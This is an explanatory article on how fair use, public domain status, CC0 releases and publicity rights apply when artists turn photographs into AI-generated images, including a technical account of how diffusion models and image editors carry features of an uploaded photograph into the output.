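# Fair use, public domain photographs and real people in AI-generated images

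## What do fair use and the public domain each settle?

Fair use and the public domain are separate grounds on which an artist may use a photograph without asking the photographer. A work is in the public domain in a given country if no copyright protects it there. Fair use is an American defence that permits some unlicensed uses of works that are under copyright. An artist who works from a public domain photograph therefore does not need fair use, because there is no copyright to infringe. Congress made this explicit in 1988 in a provision, now a note to the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*, which states that the title does not protect any work in the public domain in the United States.

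The distinction matters to anyone who uses an image generator, a program that makes pictures from written instructions and often from uploaded pictures too. An artist can upload an old press photograph and ask for an oil painting of it, or upload a portrait and ask for the same face in another century. Making a new picture from an uploaded one is called image-to-image generation. The uploaded photograph is the source photograph, and the new picture is the output.

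Public domain status applies to the photograph itself, so if a picture is in the public domain in a country, copyright there doesn't restrict any use of it, from a poster to a film. Fair use has to be judged separately for each use of a copyrighted picture. A critic who reproduces a copyrighted portrait to discuss it may have a good defence, while a company that prints the same portrait on T-shirts may have none. Copyright also protects pictures on the open internet, so finding a photograph there doesn't show that it is in the public domain or that a particular use is fair.

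### What copyright protects in a photograph

American copyright covers original works that someone has fixed in a lasting form. A photograph is fixed as soon as the photographer takes it, and it doesn't need to be registered to be protected. But the owner of an American work must register it before suing for infringement in federal court, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *What Photographers Should Know about Copyright*. The standard for originality is low enough that most snapshots meet it as easily as studio portraits do. The House committee responsible for the 1976 Copyright Act wrote, in a report that the U.S. Code reprints, that the standard requires no novelty, ingenuity or aesthetic merit.

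However, copyright protects only the photographer's artistic choices, not everything in the picture. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration of Photographs*, these choices include the subject's position, the lens, the camera's placement, the angle, the lighting and the timing. The Office gives the example of a photography club on the National Mall. If every member photographs the Washington Monument, each has a copyright in their own picture, even if the pictures share a similar perspective, because each member decided how to take it. None of them owns the view, so other visitors can photograph it too.

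The Office's list also includes "the selection of the subject matter", which can be misleading. Choosing to photograph the monument helps make a picture original, but it gives the photographer no claim on the monument, and section 102(b) of the U.S. Code excludes ideas and concepts from copyright. *Copyright Protects Your Choices, Not Your Subject* (Shkurka, 2026) describes a similar recent German ruling about an underwater photograph of a dog, which the photographer's former business partner had turned into a comic-style picture with an AI tool. The Higher Regional Court of Düsseldorf ruled against the photographer, holding that copyright generally protects composition, perspective, lighting and sharpness, but generally not the motif.

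The photographer's creative contribution is harder to separate from the subject in a posed portrait than in a photograph of a monument, because the photographer has arranged the subject. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Advertising or Marketing Photograph* counts the arrangement of persons and scenery among the elements that can make a photograph original. The tilt of a sitter's head and the shadow across the face may well be the photographer's creation, though the face itself is not.

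Copyright in a photograph normally belongs first to whoever took it. The main exception is a work made for hire, such as a photograph that a staff photographer takes as part of the job, where the employer counts as the author. Owning a print does not make someone the copyright owner. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Photography & Copyright* (2019) states that a person who has a photograph taken by someone else does not own the copyright, even if the photograph is of them.

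Section 106 of the U.S. Code gives the owner several exclusive rights. The two that matter most for image generation are the right to copy the photograph and the right to prepare derivative works, which are new works based on an earlier one, such as a painting made from a photograph. The owner also controls the distribution of copies and public display. Violating any one of these rights is infringement, so an artist can infringe by making a picture, even if they never sell it.

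Changing a photograph a great deal does not by itself avoid infringement. The House committee wrote that even "wide departures or variations" infringe if they take the author's expression and not merely the ideas. But a derivative work must incorporate some of the original to infringe, and the committee thought that music inspired by a novel would not normally do so. American courts therefore look at whether the later work took enough protected expression, a test called substantial similarity. An output that takes only the idea of a copyrighted photograph is not substantially similar to it, so the artist needs no fair use defence.

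### When fair use comes in

Fair use becomes relevant once a photograph is in copyright and an artist has taken protected expression from it without permission. Section 107 of the U.S. Code names criticism, comment, news reporting, teaching, scholarship and research as examples of purposes that can qualify. It then requires courts to consider at least four factors:

1. What is the new use for, and is it commercial or for nonprofit education?
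2. What kind of work did the artist take from?
3. How much of the photograph did the artist use, and how important was that part to the whole?
4. What does the use do to the potential market for the photograph, or to its value?

A judge weighs these considerations together, and no tally of them guarantees a result. The House committee described them as "in no case definitive or determinative" and said that each case must turn on its own facts. It considered commercial use relevant but not conclusive. Congress later added that the unpublished status of a work does not by itself rule out fair use. The committee also refused to fix the doctrine in exact rules, "especially during a period of rapid technological change". Much of the debate at the time was about photocopiers, but the open wording is why courts can apply a 1976 statute to image generators. It also means that an artist who relies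 on fair use often cannot be sure the use is fair until a court decides.

Strictly, fair use is not infringement under section 107. In a lawsuit, though, it works as a defence, and *Image-Generative AI* (Heilbut, Maggiacomo and Casey, 2024) calls it an affirmative defence, which the defendant has to raise and support. An artist who used a public domain photograph can reply more simply that the claimant owns no copyright in it.

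### Four questions about one picture

Even a complete answer about the source photograph leaves three other questions open, and each involves different people.

Fair use and the public domain address only the first question, about the source photograph. If the photograph is in the public domain, the artist doesn't need copyright permission to use it. If it is in copyright and the artist doesn't have permission, the remaining issues are whether the output took protected expression and, if so, whether fair use excuses it.

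A second question concerns the images that a developer used to train the generator. Developers typically gather these from the internet in very large numbers, and copyright owners have sued over the copying. Heilbut and colleagues divide the disputes into claims about "AI inputs" and claims about "AI outputs". They use "inputs" to mean the training images, not the photographs that users upload. The developer copied the training images before anyone used the generator, so an artist who chooses a source photograph from 1890 has no influence over what the developer copied.

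Being free to use a photograph does not give an artist copyright in what they make from it. American copyright law requires human authorship, so it protects only expression created by a person, not a machine. Shkurka, writing mainly about European and British law, points out that a restyled photograph can belong to neither the photographer nor the person who used the AI tool. Someone who plans to sell prints may care more about this than about the source photograph, since competitors can copy a picture that nobody owns.

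Neither fair use nor the public domain settles the rights of the people shown in a photograph. Copyright protects the photographer's interest in the picture, while the sitter's interests fall under privacy law and the right of publicity, a person's right under state law to control commercial use of their name or likeness. A Library of Congress guide, *Privacy and Publicity Rights*, gives the example of an advertiser who has the photographer's permission to use a portrait but may still need the sitter's. The sitter's permission may also be needed when the photograph is in the public domain. Fair use doesn't remove that need, because Section 107 limits the rights of copyright owners and doesn't mention likenesses.

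### Three photographs

Three examples show how these questions combine. In each, an artist uploads a photograph to a generator and asks for a new version. The training question is the same in all three, and so is the need for human authorship if the artist wants to own the copyright in the result. The examples differ in the source photograph and the person it shows.

Example A is "Migrant Mother", which Dorothea Lange took at Nipomo, California, in March 1936. Lange was working for the Resettlement Administration, a federal agency that assisted low-income families, when she came upon Florence Owens Thompson and her children in a tent by a pea pickers' camp. The Library of Congress' *Not an Ostrich* puts the number of exposures at six. Lange remembered five in a 1960 account that appears in the Library of Congress' *Exploring Contexts*, and said that she worked "closer and closer from the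 same direction". Copyright would have protected that kind of choice if Lange had been working for herself, but she was working for the government, and section 105 of the U.S. Code denies copyright to works that federal employees prepare as part of their official duties.

In the United States, then, an artist who uses example A needs no fair use defence. However, the House committee did not intend section 105 to affect protection in other countries, and the Library of Congress' *Rights Information* warns that photographs of this kind may be under copyright in some of them. Artists have long copied the picture and given the mother and children the features of other ethnicities, and someone who does the same with an image generator may also want to know whether they own the new version.

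Thompson's objections had little to do with copyright. She came to regret that Lange had made the photographs, which she felt had fixed her in a "Grapes of Wrath" stereotype. Her daughter said Thompson resented the picture for not showing her as the leader she was. Lange had not asked her name. Thompson has since died, so the question for an artist is whether anyone may now object on her behalf, for instance to an AI-generated image that puts her face in an advertisement.

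Example B is a hypothetical portrait of a musician, now living, that a magazine published in 1985. Its copyright is still in force and belongs to the photographer or perhaps to the magazine. All four questions are open here. Suppose the artist asks for the portrait as a stained-glass window. If enough of the photographer's lighting and pose survives in the output to infringe, the artist must turn to fair use, where the Supreme Court's decision in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, also about art made from a photograph of a musician, weighs heavily. The musician can raise a publicity claim whatever the photographer thinks. A licence from the photographer would not bind the musician, and the musician's permission would not normally bind the photographer.

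In example C, also hypothetical, a photographer has used CC0 to release a recent snapshot of a living private person. CC0 is a legal tool from the nonprofit Creative Commons that lets copyright owners give up their rights in a work, as far as the law allows. Where the waiver has no legal effect, CC0 acts as a free licence to everyone. According to Creative Commons' summary of the terms, *CC0 1.0 Universal*, anyone may copy and modify the picture, even commercially, without asking. As with example A, the artist does not need fair use, provided that the release is genuine. CC0 does not guarantee this, because the person who applies it gives no warranty of owning the copyright.

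According to Creative Commons' *CC0 FAQ*, photographers who apply CC0 to pictures of themselves give up their own publicity and privacy rights along with the copyright. In example C, however, the photographer and the subject are different people, and the subject has given up no rights. The FAQ warns users that they may need permission from anyone whose likeness appears in a work. It is less clear what a private person could demand, since the right of publicity concerns commercial use and this person, unlike the musician in example B, has no commercially valuable fame.

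## How can an artist tell that a photograph is free of copyright?

Whether a photograph is in copyright depends on who took it and for whom, when and where it was first published, and what its owner did afterwards, so an artist can rarely tell from the image alone. An American photograph can be in the public domain because its copyright has expired, its owner missed a formality that the law then required, a federal employee took it as part of the job, or its owner gave up the copyright.

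### Expired and lapsed copyrights

Age is the easiest thing to check. American copyright in older published works lasts at most 95 years and runs to the end of the calendar year, so in 2026 photographs published before 1931 are free of copyright there. Tucker (2025), in *Lifecycle of Copyright*, describes some of the works from 1930 that became free on 1 January 2026. Photographs published in 1931 will follow on 1 January 2027 unless Congress extends copyright again. The Legal Genealogist's *The copyright clock keeps ticking* (2026) recounts how Congress added 20 years to existing copyrights in 1998, after which the cut-off did not move until 2019.

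Many photographs lost protection much earlier. An owner who published a picture before 1964 had to renew the copyright after 28 years or lose it. The main rules for photographs first published in the United States, and for unpublished ones, are these:

| Photograph | How long American copyright lasts |
|---|---|
| Published before 1931 | Expired |
| Published 1931–1963 with a copyright notice | 28 years without renewal, 95 years with it |
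| Published 1964–1977 with a copyright notice | 95 years |
| Taken in 1978 or later | The photographer's life plus 70 years |
| Taken before 1978, first published from March 1989 to 2002 | The photographer's life plus 70 years, and at least until the end of 2047 |
| Taken before 1978 and still unpublished | The photographer's life plus 70 years |

Copyright in works made for hire and anonymous works lasts 95 years from publication or 120 years from creation, whichever ends first.

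To find out whether an owner renewed, the artist has to search the Copyright Office's records. Those from 1978 onwards are online and cover renewals for pictures published from 1951 onwards. For earlier pictures, the artist can search the older records, hire a searcher or pay the Office to look. According to the Library of Congress' *Copyright and Other Restrictions That Apply to Publication/Distribution of Images*, no search is conclusive, but searching shows good faith.

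A missing copyright notice is harder to rely on. According to Oregon State University, a work published with the owner's authority before 1 March 1989 is in the public domain if it had no notice, unless an exception applies. But the Library of Congress warns that a later copy may omit a notice that the original carried, or that the notice may be elsewhere in the publication. The 1985 magazine portrait in example B could have no notice beside it and still be in copyright because of a notice at the front of the magazine.

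Unpublished photographs are easy to misjudge because the date on the back of a print is when someone took the picture, not when it was published. A 1910 snapshot that never left the family album does not count as published before 1931, so its copyright depends on when the photographer died. The chart that Truman State University reproduces put the cut-off for 2025 at authors who died before 1955. For 2026, the photographer must have died before 1956. If nobody knows when the photographer died, copyright lasts 120 years from creation, so in 2026 only pictures taken before 1906 are free of copyright under that rule.

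Publication can also lengthen protection. Suppose a photographer took a picture of a street in 1900 and died in 1920, and the heirs first allowed a local history book to print it in 1995. Under the rule in Cornell University's *Copyright Term and the Public Domain* (2018), the picture is in copyright until the end of 2047. If the heirs had left it unpublished, it would be free of copyright now.

### Government photographs and gifts to the public

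The rule on federal employees' work that put Lange's "Migrant Mother" (example A) in the public domain doesn't cover everything the government pays for. According to the House committee's notes in the U.S. Code, Congress left agencies to decide whether outside contractors could keep copyright in their work, and the rule does not apply to Postal Service employees.

A government collection can also include private work. The agencies that built the collection containing "Migrant Mother" sometimes bought photographs from others. Some of the collection's pictures came from industrial corporations, according to the Library of Congress' *About the FSA/OWI Black-and-White Negatives*. The Library advises users to check for copyright when a label credits an outside source.

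Owners can also give up their copyright, and CC0 is now a common way to do it. The photographer Carol Highsmith did it by deed in 1988, when she began giving her pictures to the Library of Congress. In the deed, which Getty Images (2016) quoted in a court filing, she said that she would "dedicate to the public all rights, including copyrights throughout the world".

In December 2015 Highsmith received a letter demanding $120 for a photograph on her own website, one of those she had given away. The letter came from License Compliance Services, acting for the picture agency Alamy. TorrentFreak's *$1bn Getty Images Public Domain Photograph Dispute is Over* reports that she then found more than 18,000 of her other photographs on offer from Getty and its affiliates, and sued for $1 billion.

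She couldn't sue for copyright infringement because she had no copyright left. According to the Graphic Artists Guild, she complained that the agencies altered or removed her credit line, falsely implied that they were working with her, and deceived the public in violation of New York law. Getty Images answered that anyone may charge for copies of public domain works, as publishers do for Dickens. It also argued that the federal law on credit information applies only to those who intend to help or hide infringement, or know that infringement would result, and that nobody can infringe the copyright of a picture that has none.

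In October 2016 Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed the federal claims. Grossman LLP's *Highsmith’s Federal Claims Against Getty Images Dismissed* notes that he let the New York claim about deceptive practices go ahead, but the parties settled before the court decided it. The case therefore left open whether it is deceptive to demand payment from people who are already free to use a picture. But it shows that an agency's price, or even its demand letter, is poor evidence that a photograph is in copyright. An artist who keeps the archive's record of the dedication can send it in reply to such a letter.

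### Foreign photographs

Failure to renew or to give notice frees many American photographs but few foreign ones. In 1994 Congress restored the American copyright in many foreign works that had lost it by missing these formalities, or had never had it because the United States did not then protect works from their country. The rules are in section 104A of the U.S. Code's *Copyright in restored works*. A published photograph generally qualifies if it meets these conditions:

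- At least one author was a citizen or resident of an eligible foreign country when the photograph was made. Members of the World Trade Organization and of the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, are eligible.
- It first appeared in an eligible country, and nobody published it in the United States within 30 days.
- Its copyright at home had not expired by the date of restoration, which for most countries was 1 January 1996.

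Restoration was automatic, so a photograph can be in copyright again even if its owner never filed anything. A restored copyright lasts as long as it would have if the work had never lost protection. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Restoration Under the URAA* gives the example of a French short story published in 1935 without a copyright notice, which is protected until the end of 2030. The same calculation applies to a French photograph. The Supreme Court upheld restoration in *Golan v. Holder* in 2012. *Hoepker v. Kruger* involved a restored copyright in a German photographer's picture.

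Congress let people who had relied on the old law keep using derivative works they made before the 1994 act, provided they pay the owner reasonable compensation. An artist who generates an image from the photograph today gets no such allowance. For a foreign photograph published in 1931 or later, then, the lack of a renewal record proves little, and the artist needs to find out whether the copyright had expired in its home country by 1996.

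### Archive labels

Most artists will start from an archive's label instead of doing this research themselves. The common label "No known restrictions" is weaker than it sounds. Public Domain Image Archive's *Rights Labelling on Our Site* explains that institutions normally apply it because they lack information, not because they have proof that a photograph is free of copyright. The Library of Congress uses a different label, "in the public domain", for collections whose copyright has expired or whose creators have given it up, and "Rights status not evaluated" when it has no information about the rights.

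Being able to download a large file doesn't prove much either, since the Library displays some pictures whose creators have kept the publication rights. It always leaves the user to decide whether a picture is free to use. An honest mistake is no defence to infringement in American law, though it can reduce the damages. A label from a careful archive is still good evidence, and datasets of public domain pictures depend heavily on such labels.

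### Scans, contracts and altered copies

A museum may put its own copyright notice on a scan of an old photograph, but in the United States that claim is weak if the scan is faithful. In *Bridgeman Art Library v. Corel* (1999), a federal court in New York held that exact photographic copies of public domain paintings had no copyright of their own, however much skill they took to make, because they added nothing original.

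*Bridgeman* was a trial court's decision, which other courts need not follow, but a federal appeals court took a similar view in *Meshwerks v. Toyota* (2008). Meshwerks had measured Toyota's vehicles and built detailed digital models of them. The court accepted that this was skilled work, but found no copyright in the models because they showed the vehicles as they were, with no choice of lighting, angle or setting. The reasoning applies at least as well to a flat scan, since the operator is trying to copy the original exactly.

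European law used to be less clear, because some countries protect even unoriginal photographs for a time. In 2018 Germany's Federal Court of Justice allowed a museum in Mannheim to enforce such a right in its photographs of old paintings. Under Article 14 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, a reproduction of a work of visual art whose copyright has expired now gets no new protection unless the reproduction is itself original.

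Archives can restrict the use of a public domain photograph by contract. In the Mannheim case, the museum also succeeded against a visitor's own photographs, because its ban on photography was a condition of entry. Some donors to the Library of Congress have restricted certain uses of their collections, or all use for a number of years. A website's terms may forbid commercial use of a scan. Such terms generally bind only people who accepted them, so an artist who finds the same picture elsewhere can usually use that copy. Someone who breaks terms they did accept may face a claim for breach of contract, even though the picture is free of copyright.

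An altered copy of a public domain photograph, unlike a faithful one, may be partly under copyright. *Statement from the US Copyright Office, January 2026* explains that someone who adapts a public domain work owns any appreciable new expression they add. If a colourist has hand-tinted a portrait from 1890, the portrait is free to use but the choice of colours may not be. Removing dust and scratches is unlikely to add enough new expression to be protected. An artist who isn't sure can upload an unaltered scan and ask the generator for new colours.

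### Artworks inside the photograph

A photograph can be free of copyright while something it shows is still protected. In January 1996, John Alli, an amateur photographer, photographed the 19 steel soldiers at the Korean War Veterans Memorial in Washington during a snowstorm. The Postal Service later paid him $1,500 to use the picture on a stamp. It didn't ask permission from Frank Gaylord, who had sculpted the soldiers and owned the copyright in them, and Gaylord sued.

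In 2010 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit ruled that the stamp infringed Gaylord's copyright and was not fair use. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Gaylord v. United States*, the court found that the stamp had the same purpose as the sculpture, to honour veterans of the war. The muted colours and the snow did not change that. The majority wrote that "Nature's decision to snow" could not take away the sculptor's rights, as quoted by Courthouse News. The stamp also showed 14 of the 19 soldiers and had brought in more than $17 million. The court accepted that the stamp had not harmed the market for Gaylord's work, but found that the other factors outweighed this.

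In *Gaylord v. United States* (2015), the Federal Circuit upheld an award of $540,000 for stamps that collectors had bought and kept. Gaylord also received $33,092 for merchandise. Alli had agreed to pay 10% of his print sales to the contractor that oversaw the memorial, believing that it owned the copyright in the sculpture.

If Alli had released his photograph under CC0, the result for Gaylord's sculpture would have been the same, because Alli could give away only his own rights. An artist should therefore look for recent sculptures, murals and posters in a source photograph and consider cropping them out before uploading it. Buildings are less of a concern, since American law allows anyone to photograph a building visible from a public place.

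### Checking examples A and C

Example A is clearly free of copyright in the United States. It never had American copyright because it is a federal employee's work, so there is no renewal to look up. The Library of Congress knows of no restrictions on the series, and its record for another frame, *Migrant agricultural worker's family*, describes the negatives in the collection as public domain. The picture shows no other artist's work. If Lange had taken it for a magazine that published it in 1936 and renewed the copyright, it would not be free of copyright until 2032.

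The artist does need to choose the right copy. In one version of the famous frame, Lange had a thumb in the foreground retouched out. That change is probably too small to create a new copyright, and the Library lists this version with the rest of the series. A modern colourised copy from a poster shop is riskier, and the Library's own scan is free to download.

Example C is harder to verify, though its label looks simpler. Only the CC0 release makes the snapshot free, so the artist should check whether the uploader actually took it. A reverse image search may turn up an earlier copy under another name, and asking the uploader may resolve the question. If the photographer took the picture for an employer, the release probably had to come from the employer. A dated copy of the page is also worth saving in case the uploader deletes the original.

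### The same photograph in other countries

A photograph that passes these checks is free of copyright in the United States but may still be protected elsewhere, because copyright terms differ by country. According to The Public Domain Review's *What Will Enter the Public Domain in 2026?*, copyright in New Zealand and most of Africa and Asia generally lasts for the author's life plus 50 years. In most of the European Union, it lasts for life plus 70 years.

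Lange died in 1965, so under a life-plus-50 rule any copyright in "Migrant Mother" expired at the end of 2015. Under a life-plus-70 rule it could last until the end of 2035. Some countries protect a foreign work no longer than its home country does, which could leave this picture unprotected there. But Germany generally gives American works the full German term under an 1892 treaty, so the picture may still be in copyright there. It isn't certain that anyone would enforce that copyright. The claimant might be the American government, since the House committee saw no reason to stop it from licensing its works abroad. An artist who sells prints of an AI-generated image in Chicago and Berlin has to consider German law for the Berlin sales.

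## What does an image generator do with an uploaded photograph?

An image generator can use a source photograph in several ways, which preserve different features of it. Some settings keep the pose and framing but change the face, while other methods keep little except the face. This matters because copyright can cover the pose, framing and light but not the face.

### How a diffusion model makes a picture

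Many image generators are diffusion models, which make pictures by removing random noise. To build one, a developer adds noise to training images in varying amounts and trains a neural network to estimate what was added. The finished network can then start from noise alone and arrive at a new picture. Hugging Face's *Quickstart*, a guide from a company that publishes open-source AI software, describes the main parts of this process. In outline, it runs like this:

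1. The program fills a grid with random numbers, which would look like television static.
2. A text encoder turns the user's written instruction into numbers that steer the network.
3. The network estimates the noise in the grid, and the program removes some of it.
4. The program repeats the third step a set number of times, often 50.
5. A decoder turns the cleaned grid into pixels.

The grid is usually smaller than the final picture because most systems work on a compressed version of the image, called a latent, which takes less computing. According to *Diff-Privacy* (2023), a paper on a method for disguising faces, the early steps tend to settle the layout, and the later ones add structure and then texture.

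### Starting from a photograph

*SDEdit* (Meng, He and colleagues, 2021) showed that a model can start from an existing picture with a limited amount of noise added, rather than from pure noise. The noise hides the picture's details but leaves its broad structure, so the model fills in new details around that structure as it removes the noise. Hugging Face's Diffusers software uses this method for image-to-image generation with Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model.

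A standard formula, from *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020), gives the noised photograph:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

- x_0 is the photograph before any noise, as a set of numbers. In most systems these are the numbers of its latent.
- t is the noise level. It runs from 0, which means no noise, to a maximum that is often 1,000.
- x_t is the photograph at noise level t.
- ε is the noise. The program draws a separate random value for every number in x_0, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
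- ᾱ_t ("alpha bar") sets how much of the photograph remains, and falls from 1 towards 0 as t rises. It is the product of (1 − β_s) for every level s from 1 to t, where β_s is the variance of the noise that level s adds.

If ᾱ_t is 0.16, the program multiplies the photograph's numbers by 0.4 (the square root of 0.16), multiplies the noise by about 0.92 (the square root of 1 − 0.16) and adds the two together. Any single number is now mostly noise. But the network can still detect a dark coat against a pale wall, because neighbouring parts of a photograph tend to resemble each other, while the noise varies independently from point to point.

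Some newer models use a simpler formula to mix the picture with noise. The German company Black Forest Labs trained its image editor, FLUX.1 Kontext, on pictures mixed with noise by the formula (1 − t) · x + t · ε, where x is the picture, ε is the noise and t runs from 0 to 1.

### The strength setting

Users control the amount of noise with a setting usually called strength, which runs from 0 to 1. With 50 steps and a strength of 0.6, the program adds noise to the photograph up to the level about 60% of the way along the schedule, then runs 0.6 × 50 = 30 denoising steps. It skips the first 20 steps, which would otherwise have settled much of the layout. A strength of 0.6 does not mean that 40% of the photograph survives, because the noise does not grow evenly from level to level.

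The default in Hugging Face's *Image-to-image* documentation is 0.8, or 40 steps out of 50. The table below shows what tends to remain of a portrait at different settings, though results vary with the model, photograph and instruction.

| Strength | Steps run out of 50 | What tends to survive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 15 | Pose, framing, light and much of the face |
| 0.6 | 30 | Pose, framing and the broad pattern of light, but often not the face |
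| 0.8 | 40 | Some of the arrangement, with clear changes to layout and background |
| 1.0 | 50 | Faint traces at most |

The evidence for the middle rows comes mainly from *Diff-Privacy*, whose method runs on Stable Diffusion. At 0.6 the noise disrupted the face but kept the overall layout, and at 0.8 it changed the layout and background too. Face-recognition software matched almost none of the disguised faces to the originals. But the method also steered the model away from each original face, so that result overstates the effect of noise alone.

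A face is easy to lose because likeness depends on small differences, such as the distance between the eyes. The model replaces it using what it learned in training. Occasionally a model reproduces a memorised training image, which is a separate problem from copying the upload. If an artist runs the magazine photographer's portrait of the musician in example B at 0.6 and asks for stained glass, the result may well keep the pose and lighting but show someone else.

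High strength can change a photograph's subject but keep some of its small features, so it does not remove everything in order of size, from details up to layout. For *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data* (2024), Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart added noise to photographs of animals and objects, restored them, and compared 10,000 originals with the results. With a little noise, only details changed. At about half of the full noise schedule, the subject abruptly became something else, yet some small features of the original survived. A dog became a jaguar with the dog's paws and ears, and a car became a sofa whose armrests took their shape from the headlights.

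The threshold varies. In a similar experiment in *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), the subject changed at 60% to 70% of the schedule. Neither figure applies directly to a portrait with a written instruction, because the instruction also steers the picture towards a particular subject. Still, an artist can't assume that an output with a different subject contains nothing from the source photograph.

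Sources disagree about whether a photograph still influences the image at the maximum strength setting. According to Hugging Face, a strength of 1 "essentially ignores" the photograph. In *How img2img Diffusion Works*, McCormick (2022) still found traces at that setting. Mountain peaks appeared where a clock and pillar had been, and the sky kept roughly its old shape. The formula can account for both views. If ᾱ_t is very small but not zero at the last level, a faint version of the photograph remains, and it may or may not affect the result. An artist who wants no influence from a photograph is safer leaving it out.

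Low strength can also make the output less realistic. Meng and colleagues found that more noise made outputs more realistic but less faithful to the input, and that settings from 0.3 to 0.6 usually worked well. Their inputs were mostly rough coloured strokes and crudely edited pictures, which need more repair than a good photograph does.

### Structural guides and image prompts

An artist may want only the pose from a photograph, but a pose is hard to describe in words. *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Rao and Agrawala, 2023) introduced ControlNet, which lets the artist supply the pose as a map. Software first reduces the photograph to an outline drawing, a depth map or a stick figure of the body. An added network then converts this map into signals that steer the main model as it removes noise. The main model can start from pure noise and does not need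 the photograph itself.

The type of map determines what carries over from the photograph. A stick figure gives the position of the limbs and head and the figure's place in the frame, but no colours, light or facial features. From "Migrant Mother" (example A), it could pass on the hand raised to the face but not the worn expression. An outline drawing keeps much more, including the folds of clothing and sometimes the contours of the face. Depth maps also carry more than pose. *Skip-and-Play* (2024) reports that using ControlNet for the first 40% of the process was enough to fix an object's pose, but also passed on its shape.

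An image prompt works more like a written instruction. IP-Adapter, a common tool for this, uses an encoder to turn the photograph into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its content. The embedding then steers the model alongside the text. The output tends to keep the general subject, colours and style, but usually not the exact framing or pose, because the embedding records positions only loosely. A person in the photograph may also come out as someone of a similar type.

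Artists can combine these methods. Diffusers accepts a starting photograph, an image prompt and a text instruction for the same output, so they can take the layout from one photograph and the look from another.

### Instruction-based editors

Many current editors have no strength setting. The user uploads a photograph and types a request, such as "turn this portrait into a stained-glass window". *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025) describes one such editor, which encodes the photograph into small units called tokens and places them next to the tokens for the new picture. The new picture starts as noise, but the photograph's tokens stay free of noise, and the network can use them at every step.

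Any feature of the photograph can therefore appear in the output, and which ones do depends largely on the instruction. If the user asks for a different hair colour, nearly everything else should stay the same. If the user asks for the same person in a snowy street, the face and perhaps the clothes should stay, but the background and light should change. Users can also ask for a new subject in the photograph's style. Hugging Face's *Flux2* documentation lists no strength setting for FLUX.2, the successor to this family of models. Black Forest Labs states that FLUX.2 accepts up to eight reference images. An artist who takes a person from one picture and a room from another has to check the copyright in both.

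Researchers use face-recognition software to measure how well an image editor preserves a face. The software turns each face into a list of numbers and scores how closely two lists match, with 1 as a perfect match. Nair, Pandit and Kerner (2026), in *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*, tested six models this way on about a million images. Each model made four edits in a row to a celebrity's headshot. For most models, the loss of similarity, averaged over the four edits, was between 22% and 33%.

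In most models, pose edits reduced the face's similarity to the original more than any other type of edit, because turning a head requires the model to invent parts of the face that the photograph doesn't show. Bagel-Edit lost 53% of its similarity score on pose edits in one set of photographs, but only 19% on hair edits. The models also made about 25 unrequested changes per 100 instructions, such as turning hair brown when asked for a bob cut. All the faces belonged to celebrities, who probably appear often in training images, so the models could preserve the face of the private person in example C less accurately.

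Newer editors still have the problem. In *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models*, Ren, Zhang and Xia (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and other models on pictures of about 300 subjects. GPT-Image-2 averaged 0.68 on edits. Its score fell from about 0.71 to 0.53 after four successive edits, because each edit started from the face the previous one had slightly altered. Scores were also lower for small faces (0.56) than for large ones (0.71). The researchers work for Phota Labs, whose own product scored best, so their comparison with rivals needs more caution than the general pattern, which matches the independent test.

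People may still recognise someone even when the face-recognition score falls. Ren and colleagues point out that strangers may miss small differences that friends notice at once, and asked people who knew the subjects to judge some of the outputs. Hair, clothing and setting can also identify a person, but the scores largely leave these out.

### Fine-tuning and face preservation

An artist who wants the same person in many pictures can fine-tune a model, or train it further, on a few photographs of that person. Ren and colleagues describe the two best-known techniques. DreamBooth adjusts the model itself and ties the person to a unique word, which the artist uses in instructions. LoRA trains a much smaller set of added numbers, which takes less computation, and has become the common choice for open models.

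Fine-tuning mainly teaches the model what the photographs have in common. If they show one face in many places, the model tends to learn the face and vary the pose, framing and light. If they all come from one studio session, it may reproduce the backdrop and lighting too. In Ren and colleagues' tests, LoRA generally strengthened the likeness but sometimes made the pictures look worse, and it worked less well when several people appeared together.

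Other methods preserve a face without training on each person. *Arc2Avatar* (2025) describes one, Arc2Face, which needs only one photograph. It crops the picture to the face, uses face-recognition software to turn the face into 512 numbers, and feeds these to Stable Diffusion in place of an ordinary text description. The numbers identify the person but contain little information about how the photographer posed, lit or framed the shot. An output can therefore show a recognisable sitter while taking almost nothing from the photographer. A stick-figure guide instead preserves the pose, which may be the photographer's idea, but not the sitter's likeness.

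Phota Labs' product builds a reusable profile of a person from several photographs and can use it with different generators. In the company's tests, the product raised GPT-Image-2's average score on edits from 0.68 to 0.79. *PRIVATEEDIT* (2026) instead masks the face before an outside model edits the picture. Its results scored 0.766 for similarity to the original face, compared with 0.389 when the outside model received the picture unmasked.

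### The copies made along the way

All of these methods copy the photograph at least once before any output exists. With an online generator, the copies can include:

- **The upload.** The provider's computers receive a full copy of the file, in addition to the one on the artist's own device.
- **Working copies.** The program usually resizes the photograph and encodes it as a latent or as tokens. Image-to-image generation then adds noise to that version. One form of FLUX.2 also stores the network's internal representation of the photograph after the first step, to save time in later ones.
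- **Material derived from the photograph.** This can be an outline drawing, an embedding, a fine-tuned model or a stored profile of a face. The user or provider may keep it for later pictures.
- **Retained copies.** The provider may keep the upload and the outputs after the job ends, for instance in the user's history.
- **The output.** It may reproduce parts of the photograph, and becomes the input if the artist edits it again.

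The encoded working copy is compressed, but a decoder can rebuild the photograph from it fairly closely. Batifol and colleagues encoded and decoded 4,096 pictures and compared the results with the originals on a scale where 1 means identical. Their encoder scored 0.896 and Stable Diffusion's scored 0.720. A stick figure or a face embedding holds far less of the photograph, though a face embedding can still identify the person.

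In example A, none of these copies needs permission in the United States. In example B, uploading the portrait copies a protected photograph even if the output looks nothing like it. How much of a photograph may be reproduced in an output is a separate question.

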